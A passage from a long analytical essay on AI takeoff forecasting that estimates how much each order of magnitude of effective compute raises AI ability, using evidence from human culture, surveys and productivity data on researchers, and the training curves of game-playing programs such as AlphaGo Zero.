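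Henrich also cites an experiment in which young children and apes took the same tests. Two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from a demonstration. The odd-one-out experiments fit this result fairly well, since young children learned less than twice as fast as chimpanzees in them.

If we take away culture, the remaining gap looks much smaller, perhaps about what one would expect from half an order of magnitude. A forecaster could then keep the conversion but would have to expect less from another step, which would add another modest gain in individual ability and might fall well short of superintelligence.

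That reading goes a bit too far, because children's brains are still growing and an adult raised without culture isn't a normal adult. A comment in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* distinguishes what someone can do at their peak from what they could have learned. A prehistoric hunter and a modern engineer may have nearly the same potential to learn, although the engineer can achieve far more with modern tools. A chimpanzee raised among engineers would not become an engineer, because the capacity to absorb culture depends on the individual brain. The contributions of culture and brains to human ability therefore can't simply be separated.

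Yudkowsky similarly argues that the more of humanity's success we attribute to population size or writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. But he thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly to one another.

### Whether a threshold can recur

If the human advantage came mostly from crossing a threshold into language and accumulated culture, we shouldn't expect AI to gain as much from every further OOM. Ngo gives a reason culture might have such a threshold. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in copying can therefore preserve much more knowledge. Another commenter noted, however, that skills differ in difficulty, so they might cross the threshold one at a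 time.

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human capabilities jumped because culture let our ancestors keep what each individual learned, most of which had previously been lost. Language models learn from human writing, so they already have language and much of the knowledge people have accumulated. AI developers have no similar loss to fix.

Yudkowsky replies to the general argument by suggesting that we may be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold. People lose a great deal when they explain things, whereas AI systems could copy a skill exactly or run thousands of duplicates of the best system. He acknowledges that the first 1% might be worth more than the other 99%, so a thousand minds that share everything might achieve less than a hundred million that share a little. But he points out that the printing press came long after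 speech and writing and seems to have brought even larger returns.

He is less convinced that human level is a threshold of general intelligence, beyond which anyone can understand anything understandable and no further gains in generality remain. Many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. With endless time and paper, such a person could follow step-by-step instructions for simulating a great mathematician and still not understand the subject. Some levels of understanding are evidently beyond an ordinary human, and there is no obvious reason why the best mathematician should be the upper limit.

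A human-level AI could copy its skills perfectly as soon as it existed, so copying wouldn't need another order of magnitude of effective compute. A forecaster who expects large gains from copying should therefore count them among the abilities of human-level AI, and not use them to shorten the distance from there to superintelligence.

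## Differences in output among human experts

A forecaster who knows how many SDs of ability each OOM of effective compute adds still needs to know how much each SD increases output. An AI 6 SDs better than the best researcher might do research twice as fast or a hundred times as fast. It might be possible to determine the speedup from differences in output between ordinary and outstanding professionals, but not from brain sizes.

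If superintelligence is defined as a number of SDs, how much output each SD adds affects what AI can do at that level, but not the distance in OOMs. If it is defined as a level of achievement, such as research that goes ten times as fast, the distance is shorter when each SD adds more output.

### The value of one SD of research taste

In the AI Futures Model, research taste is the value a researcher gets from each experiment, with the median researcher set at 1. The AI Futures Project assumes that taste has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal curve. Every additional SD then multiplies taste by the same factor. The group gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so the factor is:

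> 3.7^(1 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 1.5

A researcher 2 SDs above the median therefore has about 2.3 times the median taste. The model applies the same rule to AI, so a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), at 9.3 SDs, would have about 50 times (3.7³) the median researcher's taste and 14 times the top researcher's.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, questions this extrapolation, saying he has no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. The AI Futures Project replied that its model also has a ceiling on taste, which slows the growth in practice, and that a constant factor fits well around the human range.

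The evidence for that fit is a survey of 12 people. The group used their answers to compare the value of an SD between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with its value between the median and the top. If the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median taste and each SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the researcher at the 90th percentile should have about 1.7 times the median taste, and the best should have a little over twice that person's. The answers came close to this pattern. The median ratio between the two values was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

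The group recommends taking this with "a huge grain of salt". Twelve people's impressions of their colleagues are weak evidence even about those colleagues, and provide no direct evidence about an AI 6 standard deviations beyond the best of them.

### What researchers at AI companies estimated

In an earlier survey for the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, conducted between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland questioned eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their friends' company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4. For research taste alone, the answer was 3.25.

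To convert these answers into a value per SD, a forecaster has to decide how exceptional the best person at a company is.

| Best researcher compared with the median | Value of 1 SD if the best is one in 100 | Value of 1 SD if the best is one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 times (survey, taste alone) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3.7 times (AI Futures Model, taste alone) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 6.25 times (survey, all skills) | 2.2 | 1.8 |

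These differences compound. Over 9.3 SDs, a factor of 1.5 per SD comes to about 50, and a factor of 2.2 to about 1,500.

The respondents were friends of the forecasters and may share their views, and none had ever seen a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one. A lognormal curve also doesn't fit a company's staff very well. Companies turn away weak applicants, so the worst researcher is probably closer to the median than the best one is. AI 2027 ignores this for lack of time, but this matters little when the AI is already above the median.

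The choice of population may matter less than expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has 3 to 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. The best researcher would then have about 10 to 30 times the taste of the worldwide median. If she is 5 SDs above that median, like the best person in a profession of two million, each SD multiplies taste by between 1.6 and 2.0, which is close to the figures for a single company.

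### Faster research per OOM

Tom Davidson used the AI 2027 survey to estimate how much each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute speeds up research by making the AI a better researcher. He combined the survey's figure of 6.25 with Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates a worse human expert from a better one, and got a factor of 2.2 per OOM.

This implies that the median researcher and the best are about 2.3 OOMs apart, since 2.2 to the power of 2.3 is about 6. By Greenblatt's figure, each OOM improves an AI's rank by a factor of 20, so 2.3 OOMs improve it about a thousandfold, which is reasonable for going from the middle of a large company to the top.

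Davidson first got 1.5 because he used the wrong estimate from AI 2027. He used Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that raising everyone at a real company to the level of the best would make research 2.5 times as fast. This is a smaller step than raising everyone from the median to that level, because a real company already has some excellent people. Davidson corrected the figure after a commenter pointed out the mistake.

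The corrected 2.2 is still well below the factor of 4 implied by the median settings of Greenblatt's takeoff model. To do research ten times as fast as AI at the level of the top experts, AI would need 2.9 more OOMs at a factor of 2.2 per OOM, but 1.7 at a factor of 4. The lower factor may be an undernestimate, because Greenblatt assumes that some of each OOM goes into speed and extra copies. Research might speed up more if a developer put all of it into quality.

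Davidson also thinks competition for easy discoveries may hide part of the best researchers' advantage. Suppose the best researcher in a field could make a discovery in a month that would take her nearest rival a year. If the rival started a year ago, he has already made it, so her extra ability adds nothing. An AI far above every human would have no such rivals, and could make all the discoveries that are easy for it and nearly impossible for anyone else.

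This effect should grow toward the top of the human range. Davidson suggests comparing the best researcher with the tenth best, and guesses that people would report about the same speed-up between them as AI 2027's respondents reported between the median and the best. If so, each SD would bring a much larger speed-up near the top. The survey of 12 found no such increase, but it compared the top researcher with the 90th percentile, which is only the 100th best among 1,000 people.

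### Measured differences in output

Counting papers and patents is more objective than surveys like these, which ask for guesses. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, the physicist William Shockley (1957) used figures from Bell Laboratories, other national laboratories and university departments. He found that some researchers publish at least fifty times as fast as others, a far larger difference than in how fast people run a mile or talk. According to the ecologist Brian McGill in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, the best researchers produced at least ten times as much as the average, and output followed a lognormal distribution.

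Shockley explained the shape by treating a paper as a series of eight hurdles. A researcher has to:

1. think of a good problem
2. be able to work on it
3. recognize a worthwhile result
4. know when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. decide to submit the paper
8. persist with the journal's changes.

If output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each of eight hurdles, someone whose chances are 50% better than average at every hurdle will publish about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average person. The essay *Leaky Pipelines* notes that such a gap doesn't require anyone to be many standard deviations above average at anything. The product also falls to nearly zero if any one of the chances does, so an AI with brilliant ideas but no sense of when to stop could still be a poor researcher.

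Output varies even more in other kinds of work. *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Daniel and Todd, gives figures for start-ups and bestselling authors. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) compares the spread of pay across occupations, and 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) discusses a commonly quoted figure for citations. The table converts each figure into the value of 1 SD, assuming a lognormal distribution and counting the best researcher as one in 1,000.

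| What people measured | Difference | Implied value of 1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers' pay | 90th percentile earns 1.4 times the median | 1.3 |
| Papers and patents | Best produces 10 times the average | 2.1 |
| Scientists' career citations | Top 10% get 5 times as many as the rest | 2.5 |
| Actors' pay | 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median | 3.1 |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list | Top 1% stay over 25 times as long as the median bestselling author | 4 |
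| Market value of start-ups backed by Y Combinator | Top 0.5% hold over two thirds of the total | 20 |

How much workers differ in output depends largely on whether the job limits what they can produce. Traffic and speed limits restrict how many loads even a highly skilled truck driver can deliver in a week, while nothing comparable limits the value of a company. The gaps between workers also tend to be wider in complex jobs that leave people free to decide how to work. Some limits come only from how output is measured. If a manager rates staff from 1 to 10, the best worker can't score more than ten times the worst.

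AI research is complex, and its results can reach a billion users, so it probably belongs in the lower half of the table. If a forecaster used the value per SD from start-ups, one SD would be worth more than seven SDs of research taste in the AI Futures Model.

People often describe output as following a power law, under which each further SD multiplies output by more than the last. For example, if the output of a person at the top 1 in N were proportional to the square root of N, going from the median to 1 SD above it would multiply output by 1.8, and going from 3 SDs to 4 would multiply it by 6.5. The AI Futures Model's constant factor per SD would then be far too low above the best human.

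The data on scientists seem to favor the lognormal. Zener (1970) plotted a classic set of publication counts compiled by Alfred Lotka, and the most prolific authors fell well short of the straight line that a power law predicts. *Leaky Pipelines* adds the general point that people don't always compare power laws carefully with lognormals, which sometimes fit better.

### How much of the difference is ability

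A forecaster who applies any of these figures to AI has to assume that the extra output comes from extra ability. Commenters on McGill's post raised the Matthew effect, in which researchers who succeed early attract money, students and credit that bring further success. Others pointed out that a few people with good ideas can rely on the technical work of many collaborators, which counts toward their totals.

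The size of the correction depends on how much of the variation in output is due to ability. In the table, 1 SD of papers and patents corresponds to a factor of 2.1. If ability accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of output, and luck and resources for the rest, 1 SD of ability corresponds to a factor of 1.7. If ability accounts for a third, the factor is 1.5, the same as in the AI Futures Model. The survey figure and the publication data are therefore compatible only if most of the variation in output is due to something other than ability.

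Research on programmers shows how much chance can contribute to differences in output. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) describes students who each completed ten programming assignments. On single assignments, the gap between the best and worst student was as large as 55 to 1. Over all ten, the students differed much less, because the ones who did extremely well or badly on one assignment often didn't on the next. A career's worth of papers averages out some of this noise, but most founders start too few companies for the same to happen.

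Counting papers can also understate ability, because it gives the paper announcing the transistor the same weight as a minor technical note.

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite differences in pay as further evidence that researchers vary a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as a typical postdoc. But Epoch AI also explains how a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in pay. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by only 0.12 seconds but got nearly all the attention.

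Small differences in ability can produce large differences in the value of people's work, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a huge market and several good people can't replace one excellent one. AI research meets both conditions, because companies can run only a limited number of large experiments. In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they find the same two insights. The superstar is only 1.5 times as good, but the third insight may be extremely valuable.

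Top researchers also know rivals' trade secrets and manage teams, which raises their pay further. In Shockley's day, pay instead understated differences in output. McGill reports that the best researchers earned only 50% to 100% more than average, despite producing ten times as much. Pay depends so heavily on how an industry is organized that it is weak evidence of the value of an SD.

### Researchers who set the direction

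The AI Futures Model treats a company's research taste as the average across all its researchers, human and AI. Kwa objects that the best researchers contribute more than an average reflects, because they decide what other people work on.

Suppose three of a company's 1,000 researchers have 3.7 times the median taste. Replacing them with median researchers would lower the company's average taste by less than 1%. But the real loss would be far greater if those three had been choosing everyone else's projects. The AI Futures Project had planned to replace the simple average but didn't get to it. A more accurate version would have to track how much experiment compute each person or AI controls.

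The April 2025 forecast for AI 2027 gave the best people more influence on a company's speed than a simple average would. If a company where everyone is as good as the best is 6.25 times as fast as one where everyone is median, and 2.5 times as fast as a real company, then the real company is 2.5 times as fast as the all-median one. A simple average over a lognormal distribution with the same spread would make the real company only 1.2 times as fast.

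This objection matters most while AI is catching up with the top researchers. If those researchers already steer the whole company, replacing everyone else with AI as good as them gains less than the average suggests. The objection matters less once AI has better taste than anyone at the company, because the AI could then set the direction itself, and each further standard deviation of taste would improve everyone's projects.

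### Returns above the best researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments. They reason that returns don't seem to diminish sharply near the top of the human range, and that it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were also the best possible one. They also speculate that among a million Earths, someone would have about ten times the research taste of today's best researcher.

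That last guess is hard to reconcile with the lognormal assumption. In a profession of two million, the best person from a million Earths would be only about 2 SDs above the best person on ours. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.5, her taste would be about 2.4 times as good. For it to be ten times as good, each SD would have to multiply taste by about 3.

Epoch AI's example also suggests how returns could flatten. If a superstar gets insights from three experiments in ten, an AI that never chose a useless experiment would get only 3.3 times as many from the same number of experiments. Shockley's hurdles have the same kind of limit, since the chance of clearing each one can't exceed 100%. To do much better, an AI would need experiments that each teach more or take fewer resources to run. Great researchers seem to find such experiments, so an AI may well be able to, but we can't tell from human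 researchers' success rates how far this could go.

Research taste may also depend on experience as much as on ability. A researcher learns which experiments are promising partly by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and some of that knowledge goes out of date as the field advances. If so, an AI with much more effective compute might still have to wait for experimental results before its taste improved.

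Researchers have begun to test taste directly, but the tests have trouble measuring it at the highest levels. Baig, Joren and Benton's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that an experienced researcher gets 77% right, while the best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 60%. But because human preferences determine the correct answers, an AI with better taste than the judges would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* instead uses how quickly papers gather citations, which avoids human judges but lets fame and luck affect the results again.

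## How game-playing programs passed through human skill levels

Because the rules of a game determine who won, forecasters can measure a program's skill without the human judges or citations that tests of research taste rely on. Programs have also gone far beyond the best humans at chess and Go, so forecasters can check whether progress slowed at the top of the human range.

Training records for individual programs show how much compute separates weaker play from stronger play. This is closer to what a forecaster needs than histories of these games, which show how many years programs took to get from beginner to champion.

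### Decades from beginner to champion

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score when they meet. A player rated 200 above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%. A beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional at least 2,200.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts programs as superhuman once the best program has a higher rating than any human. That happened in 2006, when Rybka was rated 2,902. The highest human rating on record is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but a single match doesn't show which player is stronger overall.

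The records for other games are less reliable. Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses for the beginner level. She inferred the date for the champion level. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half.

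The program Chinook officially became draughts (checkers) champion in 1994, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). It had drawn six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. For the video game StarCraft, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses a 2018 win over a strong professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. That is high professional level, not champion level, and the comparison also depends on how quickly the program may issue commands.

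| Game | Beginner | Strong amateur | Champion | Years from beginner to champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | about 1980 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1962 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | by 2015 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | – | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 |

The dates for strong amateur level are the roughest. The chess date comes from drawing a straight line between programs' ratings in 1957 and 2006 and finding where it crosses 1,800, which Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives as the rating of a strong club player. In draughts, Arthur Samuel's program won a game in 1962 against a man who became Connecticut champion four years later. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that Go programs had reached strong amateur level before AlphaGo beat the European champion in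 October 2015.

AI Impacts also studied two tasks that aren't games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a contest in labeling photographs. Programs passed untrained people in 2012 and a trained person only three years later. But the untrained people were five volunteers, and the trained person was the better of two researchers who had practiced on a few hundred images. Nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of training, so the true range of human skill may be much wider.

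The other task is diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that the first program, in 1996, was already close to expert level. It detected 88% of cases, compared with 82% for ophthalmologists, but gave more false alarms. In 2016 a Google program matched the experts on both measures. Johnson estimates that crossing the human range took about ten years, although her dates are twenty years apart.

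Not all other programs reached that level. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on more than 300,000 images. Most did no better than human graders, and the weakest detected only 51% of cases.

Most of the decades in the table were spent getting from beginner to professional level. For takeoff, the more relevant range is from an ordinary professional to the best one. On the same straight line, chess programs took about 16 years to get from a rating of 2,200 to 2,882. AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating the top-ranked player in 19 months. AI Impacts estimates that programs playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* took two or three years to get from the level of a weaker champion to beyond the best one.

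### What else changed during those years

Calendar time depends on how much effort people put into a game as well as how difficult the game was. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's win gave the false impression that programmers had solved draughts, so researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored draughts for more than 25 years. A team at the university began work on Chinook in 1989, and the program became champion five years later. The 38 years in the table therefore include decades when hardly anyone was working on draughts.

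The programs' hardware also changed, sometimes abruptly. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* tracks results against human players, with the caveat that the programs used very different machines. At one event in November 2014, the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors for its match in October 2015.

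Algorithms improved at the same time. Silver and colleagues compared the network design of the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with that of its successor, AlphaGo Zero. They trained both on the same games, so none of the gain came from better data. One design change added more than 600 Elo points, and another added about 600 more.

A forecaster can still get a crude exchange rate from the history of chess. Programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. Suppose that computers became 100 times as fast each decade, which means doubling in speed every 18 months. The programs then gained about 215 points per OOM of hardware. If the best human is 5 SDs above an average player with a rating of 1,500, an SD is worth about 276 points, so the rate is:

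> 215 ÷ 276 ≈ 0.8 SDs per OOM

Better programming produced part of that gain, so the rate per OOM of effective compute would be lower still. But most of those programs evaluated positions with hand-written rules and used their compute to look ahead during the game, so the rate describes returns to search rather than training. To estimate returns to training, a forecaster needs a program that learned to play.

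### Greenblatt's reading of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without using any human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore promising continuations, running 1,600 simulations per move during training.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays against itself using the search, and training adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

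After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 36 hours, it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. If compute was proportional to time, going from beginner to champion took a 12-fold increase in training compute, or 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The field of computer Go had needed more than 30 years to make the same progress.

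In a footnote to his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt looks at the upper part of this range. He reads the training curve as rising from 2,400 Elo at hour 15, around the level of the 1,000th best human, to 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat better than the best. He assumes there are between 100,000 and a million Go players. With 100,000, the 1,000th best is 2.3 SDs above the median and the best is 4.3 SDs above it. With a million, the gap is a little smaller. He uses 1.9 SDs, so the calculation is:

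> Compute: 40 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.7 times, or 0.43 OOMs
>
> Exchange rate: 1.9 SDs ÷ 0.43 OOMs ≈ 4.5 SDs per OOM

Greenblatt rounds this to about 4, more than three times his overall rate of 1.2 and within the range he got from human brain sizes.

He says that programs moved through the human range more slowly in practice than the figure of 4 SDs per OOM would predict, and he suspects that this was true of the original AlphaGo. He also warns that a single training run can make progress look faster than it is. His final range for games is 2 to 4 SDs per OOM. He calls this his best guess because he had no figures for separate, well-designed runs of AlphaGo Zero.

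### Why a single run looks so steep

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made that comparison for Hex, a simpler game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He trained about 200 programs using AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, and varied the network size, training length and board size. He saved about 2,800 copies at different points during training and had them play one another to determine their Elo ratings.

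Jones then took the best program that could be trained with each amount of compute. These programs form a frontier that rises by about 500 Elo points per OOM. A program with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two thirds of the time. This held on every board from 3×3 to 9×9.

The individual training runs had a different shape. Each one began at random play, rose steeply and then leveled off. A run can be steeper than the frontier because a large network starts out behind it. Suppose a large network and a small one have each used the same modest amount of compute. The large network has barely started to learn, because each of its games takes more compute, so it is 800 points below the frontier. By the time it has used ten times as much compute, it has caught up and is the best program available. Over that tenfold increase, the frontier has risen by 500 points and the large network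 by 1,300.

The large network gains 1,300 points from an extra OOM of compute, but this overstates the benefit of the compute. Someone with only a tenth as much would have trained a smaller network, which would have been 800 points better than the large one trained with that amount, so the true benefit is 500 points.

The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, can exaggerate progress in a similar way. Developers usually start with a high rate so that the network learns quickly, then lower it toward the end so that the network settles into better play. AlphaGo Zero's training followed such a schedule. A copy from hour 15 of a long run has missed the later, smaller changes. If the developers had planned to stop at hour 15, they would have lowered the rate sooner, and the program would probably have been stronger than that copy.

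It is less clear how much AlphaGo Zero's network size distorted the curve. DeepMind also trained a network twice as deep for 40 days. Greenblatt notes that it seemingly needed more compute than the smaller one to reach both 2,400 and 4,000 Elo, which suggests that size matters a lot and that an even smaller network might have reached 2,400 with less compute. But *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that AlphaGo Zero's network was far smaller than the best size the paper's results would predict for that much compute. Those results come from much simpler games, so the prediction may not apply to Go.

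### Comparing separate runs

Neumann and Gros trained programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. They repeated each training run six times to reduce the effect of chance. They express the result as a power law:

> Playing strength ∝ compute^α

Strength is defined so that a player twice as strong as her opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. If strength grows as compute to the power α, each OOM of compute adds 400 × α Elo points. Neumann and Gros found α to be 0.55 for both games, or 220 points per OOM. Jones's Hex programs correspond to an α of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why the figures differ so much, but suggest the cause could be the games themselves or the way each team enlarged its networks.

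DeepMind's two AlphaGo Zero runs allow a rough version of the same comparison for Go. At hour 40 of the shorter run, the program had played about 2.7 million games, if it played at an even pace, and had a rating of 4,000 on Greenblatt's reading. By the end of the longer run, the larger program had played 29 million games and had a rating of 5,185. Each evaluation by its deeper network took about twice as much compute. The comparison is therefore:

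> Compute: (29 ÷ 2.7) × 2 ≈ 21 times, or 1.3 OOMs
>
> Gain: 5,185 − 4,000 ≈ 1,200 points, or 900 per OOM

Greenblatt equates 1,600 points in Go with 1.9 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 840 points. A gain of 900 points per order of magnitude is therefore 1.1 standard deviations per order of magnitude, a quarter of the rate within the shorter run.

The table converts each result into standard deviations (SDs). Nobody has measured how widely people differ in skill at Hex or Pentago, so the table uses the SDs from Go and chess for those games.

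| Comparison | Elo points per OOM | SDs per OOM if an SD is 840 points, as in Go | SDs per OOM if an SD is 276 points, as in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, hours 15 to 40 of one run | 3,800 | 4.5 | – |
| AlphaGo Zero, hour 40 of the shorter run to the end of the longer run | 900 | 1.1 | – |
| Hex, best program for each amount of compute | 500 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Connect Four and Pentago, best program for each amount of compute | 220 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

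Every comparison between separate runs gives less than 2 SDs per OOM, the bottom of Greenblatt's range. The figure for Go is the most relevant, but two runs are too few to establish a trend. If the longer run leveled off well before it ended, some of its compute was wasted, and the true rate is higher than 1.1 SDs per OOM.

The rate could also be lower, because the program had 5 seconds per move for the final rating but only 0.4 seconds for the training curve. Jones found that a Hex program with ten times its rival's training compute could match that rival with about a fifteenth of the search. Since ten times the training compute adds 500 points, an OOM of search adds about 425. If Go were similar, the longer thinking time would account for more than 450 of the 1,200 points, and the rate would fall to about 0.6 SDs per OOM.

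### How much the search contributes

AlphaGo Zero's finished network wasn't superhuman when it chose moves without search. Its rating was 3,055, which was 2,130 points lower than with search and also lower than the 3,739 of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol.

Greenblatt thinks the returns might be closer to 1 SD per OOM for a program that can't search during play. That would require search to help a strong network more than a weak one. If search added the same 2,130 points at every stage of training, removing it would lower the whole curve without changing its slope. His guess is reasonable, because a better network directs the search toward better moves, but he gives no figures for it.

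Whether to count the search depends on what an AI researcher could do that resembles it. Language models that reason at length before answering also spend compute on each problem, and often do better as a result. But AlphaGo Zero's search works so well partly because the program can calculate exactly what position follows from any sequence of moves, and a researcher can't calculate the result of an experiment that way.

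### Progress above the human champion

Programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. The top chess program's rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020. That is about 47 points a year, slightly faster than the 43 points a year within the human range. A program rated 3,558 should score about 98% against Carlsen at his best.

DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone, an early Go program, at a rating of only about 1,900. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion had a rating of 3,144. By January 2017, AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, had won all 60 of its games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

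Nothing in AlphaGo Zero's training referred to human play, so there was no reason for its progress to slow at human level. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design on human games. That network was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. They note that human data may limit how good a system can become. Language models learn mostly from human writing at first, so near the top of the human range they may gain less per order of magnitude of effective compute than a self-taught program does.

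Games have a ceiling, since nobody can do better than perfect play. A team at the University of Alberta solved draughts in 2007, proving that either player can force a draw. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, the best programs improved by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in compute until they were almost perfect, and then stopped improving, without a long stretch of diminishing returns beforehand.

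Harder games leave more room for improvement. In Hex, the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo points each time the board gains a row and a column. If research is more like a very large board than a small one, the best possible performance may be far above that of the best human, but nobody knows how to measure how far.

Chess programs may be getting close to their ceiling. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that by 2020 a draw was the most likely outcome at the top level. Draws hide differences in ability. If the better program draws nine games and wins the tenth, it scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points. It might be much better at finding strong moves and still be unable to win more often. Similarly, AI Impacts notes that a draughts program that never loses could still get better at beating opponents who make mistakes.

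Go programs still seem to have plenty of room to improve. Greenblatt guesses that a program trained today with 10²⁵ operations, 3 to 8 OOMs more than the first program to beat the best human, would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The AlphaGo Zero runs allow a rough check of this guess. If each Earth had a million players, the best player from a billion Earths would be about 3.2 SDs above our best. At 1.1 SDs per OOM, a program would need about 3 OOMs more compute to reach that level.

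His expectation therefore holds over most of his range, if gains continue at the same rate and perfect play isn't too close. But at that rate, a program 3 to 8 OOMs past the best human would be only about 3 to 9 SDs better. The AI Futures Project's standard for superintelligence, twice the gap between the median and the best, would require a lead of about 9.5 SDs at Go. So a program that no human could realistically beat might still not meet it.

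At 4 SDs per OOM, the same program would be 12 to 32 SDs above the best human and would easily qualify. A forecaster can't tell which rate is right from results against people, because a program that wins every game could be at any of these levels.

### From board games to research

AlphaGo Zero had advantages that an AI researcher wouldn't have. DeepMind gave it the exact rules of Go, which it used to look ahead and to score finished games. Every game produced a clear winner. It could play millions of games in a few days, at 0.4 seconds per move.

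An AI can't practice research as quickly as it can practice Go, or with as little compute. An experiment in AI can take days and occupy thousands of chips, and the result may not show whether it was worth running. If an AI needed a million research projects to improve its judgment as much as AlphaGo Zero improved in a day, it couldn't get them, however much effective compute went into training. The same increase in effective compute could therefore improve research taste much less than it improved skill at Go.

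Some parts of research are more like games. A computer can check a formal proof or run tests on a piece of code, so an AI can practice these skills easily and get reliable feedback. A forecaster might reasonably expect rates in such work to be like those for games. Choosing a research direction is at the opposite extreme, and diagnosis is closer to it than to Go. The standard for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy pools several experts' opinions, so it has the same weakness as tests of research taste that rely on human judges.

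The worst players in AI Impacts' chess record are beginners, so much of the human range comes from practice rather than ability. AI Impacts suggests that training may matter less for general intelligence, and that crossing times as long as those in board games may be unusual elsewhere. If differences in training make the human range unusually wide in chess and Go, an SD in those games represents a larger improvement than an SD among trained professionals, and the rate for games would underestimate the rate for research.

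An SD is worth about three times as many Elo points in Go as in chess, so a gain of 500 points per OOM equals 0.6 SDs per OOM in Go and 1.8 in chess. Without a comparable measure of how much researchers differ, a forecaster can't tell which game is the better guide.

Programs can also develop skills in a different order from people. People learning Go soon learn to recognize ladders, sequences of captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, after many things that people find harder. This does little harm in a game, because the final score combines all of a player's skills. In research, an AI with a comparable gap might still need people to do the work it couldn't, even if it were far better than them at nearly everything else.

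## How effective compute is measured

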